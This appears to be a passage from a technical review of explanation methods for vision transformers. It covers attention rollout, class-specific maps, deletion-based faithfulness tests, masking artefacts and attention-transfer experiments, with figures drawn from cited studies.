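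### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use plain rollout, sometimes with narrower claims. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict a single number, and interprets the result as a summary of attention, not as an exact account of how the token vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses the original equal split for a vision transformer, and argues that rollout shows how information moves through the network more directly than gradient-based methods do. It does not apply rollout to Swin-Tiny, whose attention matrices differ in size between stages and have no [CLS] row to draw.

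*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) applies gradient-weighted rollout to ViT, DeiT, DINO and Swin. *PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses both plain and gradient-weighted rollout to study images altered to fool a network. The formula for gradient-weighted rollout varies. The Orobix code averages the heads before removing negative values, so contributions of +0.4 and −0.4 cancel. The formula in *PROTEGO* uses LRP relevance and does not remove negative values.

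Several newer methods each change one part of the procedure. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight each head before combining the layers. *There is More to Attention* (2025) applies a statistical filter to the attention weights, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) extends relevance propagation to positional information. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) examines methods from text processing that trace contributions forward through the network, and recommends leaving out the first few layers.

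Su and Luo's method, BiCAM, abandons the multiplication. It computes a signed score for each patch *j* and adds the scores over heads and layers:

$$m_j = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \alpha_{j}\left(v_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_{\text{CLS}}}\right)$$

Here α is a softened version of the attention weight from [CLS]. Without the softening, each term would equal the gradient times the attention weight, as in the 2021 method before it removes negative values. BiCAM keeps negative values, so a map for "zebra" can mark the zebra as evidence for the class and an elephant beside it as evidence against the class.

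BiCAM uses the last eight of 12 layers. On PASCAL VOC 2012, this gave an overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.28 for all 12 layers and 0.15 for the last one alone. Su and Luo attribute the lower score for all 12 to noise from the early layers, although including them slightly improved faithfulness. BiCAM also softens the attention weights by halving the logits before the softmax, which turns a ratio of 100 to 1 between two weights into 10 to 1. Without this softening, the overlap fell to 0.105. The maps with the highest overlap therefore rely on weights that the network did not use to make its prediction.

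Adding the layers avoids the build-up of weight on a single token but loses the indirect routes that rollout was designed to follow. In the two-layer example, BiCAM gives p2 a score of zero because [CLS] never attends to it directly.

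## Deletion tests of whether highlighted patches drive predictions

When an attention map is brightest on the right object, readers often conclude that the network used that object to make its prediction. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) drew this conclusion in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* about networks that tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in their training set appear against water, so a network could do fairly well by recognising only the background. In their vision transformer, the patches that received the most attention lay on cues such as the beak and claws. They concluded that attention guides the network to the parts of the image needed for the prediction.

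Ghosal and colleagues also got more direct evidence by changing the images. They pasted each of 11,788 birds onto a water background and a land background. When ViT-B/16 classified one image of a pair correctly, it gave the other the same label 93.9% of the time. The background therefore rarely decides the prediction. But the swap leaves the whole bird in place, so it can't show whether the beak and claws matter more than the wings or the outline.

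The attention pattern doesn't show that the model relies on beaks and claws either. Ghosal and colleagues report that patches all over the image attend most to the same few patches, but this also happens with attention sinks, which usually lie on the background. Testing the claim requires hiding the beak and claw patches and checking whether this lowers the probability of "waterbird" more than hiding the same number of other patches does.

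### From a ranking to a score

A deletion test does this for a whole map, hiding patches from brightest to dimmest and recording the probability of the predicted class after each step. The usual score is the area under the resulting curve, or deletion AUC:

$$\text{Deletion AUC} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x_{-f})\, df$$

Here *c* is the predicted class and *x* with subscript −*f* is the image without the brightest fraction *f* of its patches. If the map ranks the patches well, the probability falls quickly and the area is small.

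Suppose an image has only four patches and the network initially assigns its prediction a probability of 90%. The table gives the probability after each patch deletion, first in the map's order and then in reverse.

| Order of hiding | 0 hidden | 1 hidden | 2 hidden | 3 hidden | 4 hidden | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Dimmest first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.700 |

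The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the points. Some researchers also report an insertion AUC, which starts from a fully hidden image and reveals the brightest patches first. If both tests fill hidden patches in the same way, this produces the same images as hiding the dimmest patches first, in reverse order, so the two scores match. In the example, both are 0.700.

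Subtracting the first area from the second gives 0.425. A random ranking averages zero on this difference, because its reverse is just as random. A deletion AUC alone has no such reference point. If a network is so fragile that random deletion gives 0.3, a map that scores 0.275 is hardly better than chance.

### Rollout against class-specific maps

Su and Luo used this difference, where a higher score is better, to compare their method, BiCAM, with three others: attention rollout, the LRP-based method of Chefer and colleagues, and AG-CAM, an earlier method that weights attention by class gradients. They set the 196 patches of a ViT-B/16 input to zero one by one.

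| Map | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| LRP-based | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AG-CAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

Rollout's scores are all above zero, so its maps contain information about what the network uses. BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM on ImageNet is small, and AG-CAM does slightly better there if only brightest-first deletion is counted (0.161 against 0.165). Since Su and Luo were testing their own method, the gap between rollout and all three class-specific methods is more convincing than BiCAM's lead.

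This gap is much wider on photographs with two classes of object. On VOC, most of it comes from hiding the brightest patches first, which gives an area of 0.714 for rollout and 0.520 for the LRP-based method. The areas are close in the reverse order, at 0.862 and 0.923. Hiding the patches that rollout marks as most important therefore often leaves the network confident in its answer.

Rollout produces the same map for every class, which would explain this. If the map for a photograph of a dog and a cat is brightest on the cat, the test hides the cat first and the probability of "dog" hardly falls. This particular mistake can't occur in an ImageNet photograph with a single object.

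Class blindness may not be the only reason rollout's overlap with the target object was 0.36 on ImageNet but only 0.07 on VOC. If the map highlighted one of two similar objects at random, the overlap should fall by about half, but it fell by four fifths. VOC objects may also be smaller or harder for rollout to find. Scoring rollout separately for the two classes in each photograph would help separate these explanations, because class blindness should produce a good score for one class and a poor score for the other.

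On COCO, rollout overlapped with the target object slightly better than the LRP-based method did (0.133 against 0.116), but its deletion score was less than half as high. When BiCAM's attention weights were softened further, its deletion score on VOC rose from 0.463 to 0.490, but its overlap with objects fell from 0.370 to 0.206. Tuning a method for maps that look right may therefore make them less faithful.

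### An audit of industrial images

Rollout did much better in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, at least on one of two datasets. The researchers trained a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, to sort wafer maps into nine classes, including "no defect". A wafer map is a picture of a silicon wafer that shows which chips work and which are faulty. The researchers hid pixels by setting them to zero, the value for background in these pictures.

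They compared rollout with Grad-CAM and RISE. Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, combines the features of a late layer according to their gradients for the class. RISE treats the network as a black box. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and rates each pixel by the network's confidence when that pixel is visible. The table gives deletion AUCs, where lower is better, for one trained ViT-Tiny.

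| Ranking | Deletion AUC on wafer maps |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Rollout | 0.221 |
| Random | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

Grad-CAM's ranking of pixels did no better than a random order in this network. Hiding the 5% of pixels that rollout ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 0.36 on average. Over three training runs, rollout had an average deletion score of 0.211, compared with 0.367 for the last layer's [CLS] attention. Lower is better, so combining the layers helped considerably.

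The scores varied with the kind of defect. Rollout scored 0.073 when the faulty chips clustered in the centre of the wafer, but 0.593 when there was no defect. No single region can show that a wafer has no fault, so the second score is weak evidence against the map.

RISE has an advantage in this comparison because it measures how the network responds when pixels are set to zero, and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero. Its low deletion AUC shows that a much better ranking exists for this test, but not that RISE would also win under a different one.

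The second collection, MVTec AD, contains photographs of manufactured objects, and the networks had to separate defective objects from intact ones. This time the researchers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. For the vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, RISE scored best at 0.656, compared with 0.770 for rollout and 0.857 for last-layer attention. For the other three networks, Grad-CAM beat RISE. Rollout on ViT-Tiny did worse than Grad-CAM on each of those three networks, though it had done better than all three on wafers.

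The win also depended on how finely RISE divided the image. With a 16 by 16 grid of masks instead of 8 by 8, its score for ViT-Tiny worsened from 0.656 to 0.989, although the researchers tested the finer grid on 50 photographs and the coarser one on 200.

Rollout's maps overlapped best with the defects on MVTec AD, scoring 0.244, compared with at most 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other networks. The paper argues that the attention covers the defect but doesn't rank pixels by how much the network relies on them. If so, the maps localise defects well but are unfaithful to how the network makes its predictions.

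Because this task has only two classes, a network may classify even an all-black image as "defective". The probability of that class would then stay high whatever order the test deletes pixels in. A random ranking would show whether this happened, but the audit reports one only for the wafer maps. Without it, a deletion AUC of 0.770 could mean that the map is poor or that masking hardly changes the prediction. Comparing deletion AUCs between networks is also risky, since the difference may come partly from the networks rather than the maps.

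### Hiding one group of pixels at a time

An ordinary deletion test removes the dimmest patches last, so it never measures their effect on an otherwise intact image. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) designed a score called SaCo to avoid this. They sort the pixels by their brightness in the heatmap into ten equal groups, replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, and record how far the model's confidence falls.

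SaCo then compares every pair of groups. If the brighter group causes at least as large a fall as the dimmer one, the difference in their brightness counts in the map's favour. Otherwise it counts against the map:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

Here *s* is a group's total brightness, the groups are ordered from brightest to dimmest, and σ is +1 for a pair in the expected order and −1 otherwise. The result lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero for random maps.

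For example, suppose three groups have brightness 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and hiding each one lowers the confidence by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group is brighter than the other two and causes a larger fall than either, so its differences in brightness from them, 0.3 and 0.5, are added. The second group is brighter than the third but causes a smaller fall, so their difference of 0.2 is subtracted. The score is the result, 0.6, divided by the sum of all three differences, 1.0, which gives 0.6.

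Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over three vision transformers on ImageNet and repeated the test with fewer groups and with more. The table shows six of the ten methods. ATTCAT combines attention with token features and gradients.

| Map | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
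| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| LRP-based (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |

Attention-based methods are more faithful than others mainly when they also use gradients, although the paper concludes that they are generally more faithful. Adding gradients to last-layer attention raised its score from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining the layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245. Plain rollout scored below the LRP-based method, which Wu and colleagues do not count as attention-based.

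The results match Su and Luo's ordering of rollout and the two class-specific methods that both studies cover in some form. They also match the wafer audit's finding that rollout is more faithful than last-layer attention. But the ranking depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT scores below rollout with five groups and almost ties for first place with twenty.

SaCo also depends on a map's contrast. Squaring the brightness values in the example gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. The network and the order of the groups stay the same, but the score rises from 0.60 to about 0.77. Wu and colleagues prove that rescaling all the values by the same factor doesn't change the score, but their proof doesn't cover squaring. A low score can therefore come from the way a method spaces its values, even if it ranks the groups well.

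### Filtered maps and human gaze

A cleaner map can look more convincing without being more faithful. *There is More to Attention* tests a filtered version of rollout. This version multiplies the attention matrices separately for each head, keeps only the weights well above that head's average, and adds up what remains. A second version first multiplies the attention by class gradients.

The researchers used two image collections with records of where people looked or pointed. MexCulture contains photographs of Mexican buildings, and SALICON contains scenes with several objects. The table gives each map's deletion AUC, where lower is better, and its correlation with the human records.

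| Map | MexCulture, deletion | MexCulture, human match | SALICON, deletion | SALICON, human match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.324 | 0.550 |
| Filtered rollout | 0.323 | 0.450 | 0.323 | 0.603 |
| Filtered, with class gradients | 0.282 | 0.489 | 0.321 | 0.676 |

On MexCulture, filtering improved both measures a little, but class gradients improved the deletion score more than filtering did. On SALICON, the maps came much closer to the human records, but their deletion scores barely changed. Someone judging the SALICON maps by eye would see a clear improvement that the deletion test doesn't confirm.

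The deletion test may not be sensitive enough on SALICON, where all seven methods in the paper scored between 0.312 and 0.325. A measure that compares brightest-first with dimmest-first deletion separated them better. On this measure, where higher is better, a random map scored 0.002, filtered rollout 0.075 and the version with class gradients 0.30.

The same experiment included a fixed blob in the centre of the image, a baseline that overlap tests often lack. On ImageNet the blob scored 1.26, compared with 0.02 for a random map and 8.05 for filtered rollout. The tendency of subjects to be centred therefore explains only a small part of filtered rollout's score.

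### Removing one token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, skip the attention map and measure each patch's effect directly. They run a photograph through ViT-B/16, then run it 196 more times, each time without one of its patch tokens. The influence of token *k* is the fall in the probability of the correct class:

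$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

They then ask whether the network relies on the object, a question Ghosal and colleagues had approached through attention. They divide the average influence of the tokens outside the object's box by the average influence of those inside, and do the same with the largest influence in each region. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings matter more.

The test compared three networks, one trained with labels, one with DINO and one with MAE. It used 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, excluding those in which the bounding box fills nearly the whole image.

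| Training | Average influence, outside ÷ inside | Largest influence, outside ÷ inside |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 |

DINO's predictions depended most on the object, which fits its object-shaped attention maps. MAE relied on the surroundings more than either of the other networks here, although Walmer and colleagues had found that its maps overlapped with objects about as well as DINO's. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of MAE, so this is only a hint that a network's attention maps can match objects well even when its predictions depend less on them.

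In some photographs, Kang and colleagues found the most influential tokens on a watermark. In photographs labelled "ping-pong ball", the largest influence outside the box was on average three to five times the largest influence inside, depending on the network. The ball often covers a single patch, and the researchers think the networks infer it from the rest of the scene.

But a high ratio doesn't always mean the network has learned a misleading shortcut. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few of the plants, so the rest of the field counts as surroundings. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their ratios measure reliance on anything outside the box, whether or not it is relevant to the class.

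### Effects of the mask itself

Training images rarely contain rows of black squares, so when confidence falls after masking, the network may be reacting to the squares rather than to the loss of what they cover. Wu and colleagues show how serious this can be with a photograph of a linnet. Once they had hidden the top 30% of the pixels, confidence had fallen by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by a gradient-weighted map, raw attention or a random map. Beyond that point, the test was barely useful for distinguishing good maps from bad ones.

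Kang and colleagues reply by removing tokens instead of painting over patches. A transformer accepts a list of tokens of any length, so nothing has to fill the gap. They cite earlier experiments by Jain and colleagues in which removing tokens represented missing content better than a fill value did. The argument is persuasive when one token out of 196 is removed, but a list with only 40 tokens left may again be unlike anything in training. Removing tokens therefore doesn't fully solve the problem for a deletion curve that removes most of them.

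Removing a token also shifts its attention weight to the other tokens. If the token was an attention sink, this shift could change the prediction even though the patch's content was irrelevant. Painting over the pixels, as in the masking probe by Shi and colleagues, leaves the token in place. It is therefore a better test of whether the network needs what the patch shows, provided that a suitable fill exists.

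The fill used for hidden pixels can change which method ranks first. When the wafer audit filled them with a blurred copy of the image instead of zeros, rollout's deletion AUC rose from 0.221 to 0.693. A convolutional network with Grad-CAM rose only from 0.486 to 0.559 and took first place. The researchers suggest that blurring a small cluster of faulty chips leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, so the test does not remove the evidence that rollout had correctly found.

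This is plausible for wafers, where zero clearly means background. In a photograph, zero may mean black or mid-grey, depending on how the network scales its input, and neither is what a photograph would naturally show in place of a missing beak. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* concludes that faithfulness is a property of the combination of network, map and masking method. If so, a published deletion score means little unless it is reported with the fill and a random baseline that uses the same fill. The audit gives no such baseline for blurring.

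Even a random baseline doesn't control for every effect of the mask, because random deletion scatters holes across the image, while a map's brightest patches often form a compact block. A network may react differently to the two patterns, so hiding a block of the same shape elsewhere in the image would be a closer comparison.

The order of removal also affects how methods rank. Wu and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, came first when they removed the most important pixels first and last when they removed the least important first. Removing the brightest patches first tests whether the network can do without them, while removing the dimmest first tests whether the bright ones are enough. Wu and colleagues take the change in ranking as a reason to abandon cumulative deletion, but a method can succeed on one test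 and fail on the other, which is a reason to report both scores.

### Redundant evidence

Masking can also miss patches that the network uses. Suppose a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 if the beak or the webbed feet are visible, and 0.1 if both are hidden. Hiding only one of them leaves the probability at 0.9, so each patch has zero influence by the measure of Kang and colleagues, even though hiding both lowers the probability to 0.1.

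Kang and colleagues describe this limit using Shapley values, which average a token's effect over every possible order of adding the tokens to the image. In the example, the beak and the feet would each have a Shapley value of 0.4. The influence score measures only the effect of removing a token from the complete image and leaves out its interactions with other tokens.

Cumulative deletion handles this case better. In an image of four patches, two of them background, a map that ranks the beak and feet first has a deletion AUC of 0.40. A map that ranks the beak first and the feet last has 0.80, because the probability stays at 0.9 until the feet are deleted. The insertion AUC is 0.80 for both maps, since revealing the beak is enough to restore the prediction. SaCo detects the pair only if the beak and feet fall into the same group, because it hides one group at a time. Cumulative tests reveal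 redundancy because they mix the effects of different patches, a property that Wu and colleagues criticise.

Testing every pair of patches would also work, but 196 patches form 19,110 pairs. RISE tests some of these combinations with less computation because each of its masks hides about half of the image. In the example, about half of the masks hide the feet, and under those masks the prediction depends on whether the beak is visible.

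Because different patches can carry redundant information, masking can show that a network depends on certain patches but can't show that it never uses them. If hiding a waterbird's beak and claws lowers the probability much more than hiding a block of the same size and shape on its wing, and does so with more than one fill, the network depends on the beak and claws. If the probability stays the same, the network may still use them when the rest of the bird provides less evidence.

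## Copying attention patterns from one model to another

Deletion tests change the image and allow the attention weights to change with it. Another approach is to fix the attention weights and train the rest of the network with them in place. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* to find out what a network learns in pre-training, before it is trained on its final task. They found that attention patterns alone can provide most, and sometimes all, of the benefit of pre-training, which is usually attributed to learning useful features. This is strong evidence that attention matters causally, but it concerns millions of weights together, and a heatmap shows only a few hundred of them.

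### Attention copy and attention distillation

Only attention moves information between tokens, so a researcher can combine the attention patterns from one network with the rest of the computation from another.

The main experiments used a ViT-L teacher trained with MAE on ImageNet. The student had the same architecture but started from random weights, and it learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

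In attention copy, the teacher processes each photograph first, and the student uses the teacher's attention matrices in place of its own, in every head of every layer:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A^{\text{teacher}}_{ij}\, v^{\text{student}}_j$$

The teacher stays frozen, and the student learns everything else from the labels. Because the student doesn't compute its own attention patterns, it can't run without the teacher.

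In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention, and an extra term in the loss pulls it towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{layers, heads}} H\big(A^{\text{teacher}},\, A^{\text{student}}\big)$$

Here *H* is the cross-entropy between corresponding rows of the two matrices, and λ sets the weight given to matching them. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

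| Training of ViT-L | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0% |
| Attention copy | 85.1% |
| Attention copy from a fine-tuned teacher | 85.6% |
| Attention distillation | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all the pre-trained weights | 85.7% |

Attention copy recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 accuracy points that separate fine-tuning from training from scratch, and distillation recovered all of them. The patterns have to come from a trained network, since accuracy fell to 72.7% for copy and 76.3% for distillation when the teacher was randomly initialised. Part of distillation's small lead over copy may come from longer training, because distillation ran for 200 epochs and copy ran for 100.

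### Checking for relearned features

A ViT-L has about 15 million attention weights per photograph, which might be enough for the student to reconstruct the teacher's features. To check for this, Li and colleagues used CKA to compare each student's layers with those of the fine-tuned network. The students were about as dissimilar to it as a network trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned network also raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the two networks make partly different mistakes.

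Training a student to copy the teacher's features gave 81.3%, much worse than copying its attention. It is unclear whether copying features helped or hurt, because the paper lists training from scratch as 79.7% in this comparison and 83.0% elsewhere without explaining the difference.

These checks make it unlikely that the students simply rebuilt the teacher, but they don't show that pre-trained features are useless. In attention copy, the teacher still uses its features to compute the attention patterns for every new photograph. Copying only the teacher's value vectors, while the student learned its own attention, gave 84.4%, which captures about half of the gain from fine-tuning. Value vectors carry content, so pre-training evidently teaches useful content as well as useful attention patterns.

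### Layers, heads and queries

Copying more layers always helped, and the later layers helped more than the early ones. Accuracy nearly stopped rising once the student had the last 15 of the 24 layers. Li and colleagues infer that a network can learn low-level features by itself if it is given the way to combine them. Accuracy also levelled off at 12 of the 16 heads per layer. Li and colleagues always copied the first heads in the list, so a better selection might need fewer heads.

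Copying only the queries gave 85.6%, half a point more than copying the complete attention pattern. The student still learns its own keys, so it can depart from the teacher's pattern where the new task requires it. The student therefore does not need to match the teacher's maps exactly to benefit.

### Where transfer falls short

The match with fine-tuning holds for ImageNet when the teacher was also trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found larger gaps with other photographs and with a smaller network. The table gives accuracy in percent. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because standard classifiers mislabel them.

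| Test | Scratch | Fine-tuning | Copy | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2 | 83.8 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.0 | 56.5 | 48.9 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 82.5 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 83.4 |

Copying attention from a teacher trained on COCO photographs gave 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, hardly better than training from scratch, while fine-tuning gave 85.2%. In object detection on COCO, distillation recovered 4.5 of the 7.2 points that fine-tuning gained.

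Transferring DINO's object-shaped attention to a ViT-B gave little or no gain in accuracy. Copying the attention gave 82.3% and distilling it gave 82.8%, compared with 82.5% for training from scratch. However, fine-tuning DINO itself reached only 83.2%, so its pretraining had little benefit to pass on.

### Teachers that make students worse

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 pre-trained networks from 11 families. Seven families helped the student, including DINO, MAE and the label-trained DeiT. DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2 made the student up to 5.1 points worse than one trained from scratch.

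Their training lasted only 20 epochs, after which a small network trained from scratch reached 63.1%. Distilling DINO's attention added 12.0 points. Li and colleagues saw only a tiny gain in longer runs, which suggests that DINO's attention patterns mostly speed up learning. Slow learning doesn't fully explain the failures of the DINOv2 students, which still trailed the network trained from scratch in runs of 100 epochs.

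Qin and colleagues traced the failures to parts of the teacher that the standard student lacks. DINOv2, for example, uses LayerScale, learned factors that rescale what each branch adds to a token. When they gave the student the missing parts with random starting values, all four teacher families helped it. For the small DINOv2, the effect of distillation changed from −1.5 to +10.2 points. The extra parts alone lowered accuracy, so the gain came from enabling the student to use the transferred attention. The benefit of copying an attention pattern therefore depends on the student's architecture.

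The paper describes its copying method as freezing the teacher's attention *weights* inside the student. That would reproduce the teacher's maps only if the student's tokens also matched the teacher's, so the distillation results are easier to interpret, though the standard student failed to match DINOv2's attention in the last three layers. Even when distillation was limited to the first nine layers, which it could match, the student scored 3.2 points below one trained from scratch.

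The same group found a further limit with linear attention, which uses less compute because it avoids calculating a weight for every pair of tokens. In *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) copied the query, key and value projection matrices into linear-attention networks and gained little or nothing. Copying the MLP weights provided most of the benefit of pre-training, but the attention had to be distilled by matching its outputs, which depend on the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

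Attention can also guide networks that generate images. In *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to match DINOv2's attention in its middle layers. After 40 epochs, its FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 13.6, compared with 24.3 without this guidance. Matching DINOv2's features instead worked better, giving 10.7, whereas Li and colleagues had found that attention worked better than features for classification with MAE. Using both gave 9.9, but training went best when the researchers switched the guidance off after 50 epochs, so a pattern that helps early in training can limit the generator later.

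### From 15 million weights to one heatmap

The transferred pattern contains 24 × 16 × 197 × 197 weights, or about 14.9 million. A [CLS] map from one head of the last layer shows 196 of them, about one in 76,000. None of these papers reports transferring only that row, so they don't establish how much of the benefit comes from it.

To test the effect of removing part of the pattern, Li and colleagues averaged the teacher's attention in one respect at a time before copying it.

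| Average over | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1% |
| Layers | 82.7% |
| Heads | 82.2% |
| Query tokens | 79.9% |
| Photographs | 79.7% |

Every average lowered accuracy below the 83.0% of a network trained from scratch. Averaging the heads had a larger effect here than it does in a published map, because it forced the student to use the same pattern in all 16 heads of a layer. The result still shows that the benefit of copying attention depends on differences between heads, which an averaged map hides.

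The best distilled student learned to match the teacher's attention in only the first 18 layers. It was as accurate as a fine-tuned model, even though its last-layer [CLS] maps looked less like the teacher's than like those of a network trained from scratch. Comparing the usual heatmaps of teacher and student would have wrongly suggested that the transfer had failed.

Attention copy gives a clear reason not to infer a model's prediction from its attention map. The teacher reconstructs missing pixels and the student classifies objects, but their attention maps are identical because the student uses the teacher's. If someone trained another student with the same attention patterns to distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones, a photograph of a dog on a sofa would still produce the same map. The networks differ in their value vectors, MLPs and classifiers. The map can show that [CLS] collects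 information from the dog's patches, but not whether that information raises the score for "dog", "indoors" or no class.

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, reports similar evidence. He distilled the attention of an MAE teacher into small vision transformers, using 100 ImageNet classes. The students' attention diverged from the teacher's by an average of 0.017, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned networks. One student, stopped after 145 epochs, reached 82.5% accuracy, and another, stopped after 290, reached 88.0%. Both had almost the teacher's attention, but given their accuracies, they must have disagreed on more than 5% of the photographs. The small remaining differences in attention were largest in the [CLS] rows of the deepest layers, which people usually draw, so those maps may have differed more than the average suggests.

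Ponnock also measured how much of its accuracy each network kept on unusual images, such as sketches. When training stopped early, the distilled students kept 1.8–5.8 percentage points less than the fine-tuned networks. After full training, the gap shrank to 0.1–1.1 points, while a measure of how much different tokens attend to the same places hardly changed. Li and colleagues had completed their training schedules, so early stopping can't directly explain the gap they found.

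He then penalised the students when different tokens attended to the same places, which changed their attention but had no detectable effect on robustness. With three runs per setting, the test could have missed an effect of a few points. Ponnock concludes that attention overlays show "where a model looks, not what it knows", within the small-scale setting he studied.

Layers with different attention maps can also compute the same thing. Li and colleagues describe a layer that averages the whole image using two heads. One head can attend everywhere while the other has zero values, or the heads can divide the image into top and bottom halves, or into left and right halves. With suitable values, all three arrangements give the same output.

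A map's overlap with objects also doesn't predict how useful the attention is. Qin and colleagues measured how well boxes drawn from the last-layer [CLS] maps matched human-drawn ones. DINO scored 79.9, DINOv2 69.8, CLIP 68.9 and DeiT 51.6. DeiT scored lowest but helped the standard student, whereas DINOv2 and CLIP harmed it. DeiT had learned from ImageNet labels, which may have made its attention especially suitable for this task. But the repaired students show the same mismatch, since adding the missing parts made distillation from BEiTv2 beneficial while lowering the student's box score from 68.2 to 51.6.

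Attention copy would make it fairly easy to test a single map directly, because the student receives its attention weights as an input. A researcher could replace only the last layer's [CLS] weights with uniform ones and record how the class probability changes for the photograph the map came from. If the probability hardly changed, the map's pattern would have little effect on that prediction, even though the student had needed the teacher's attention to learn the task.
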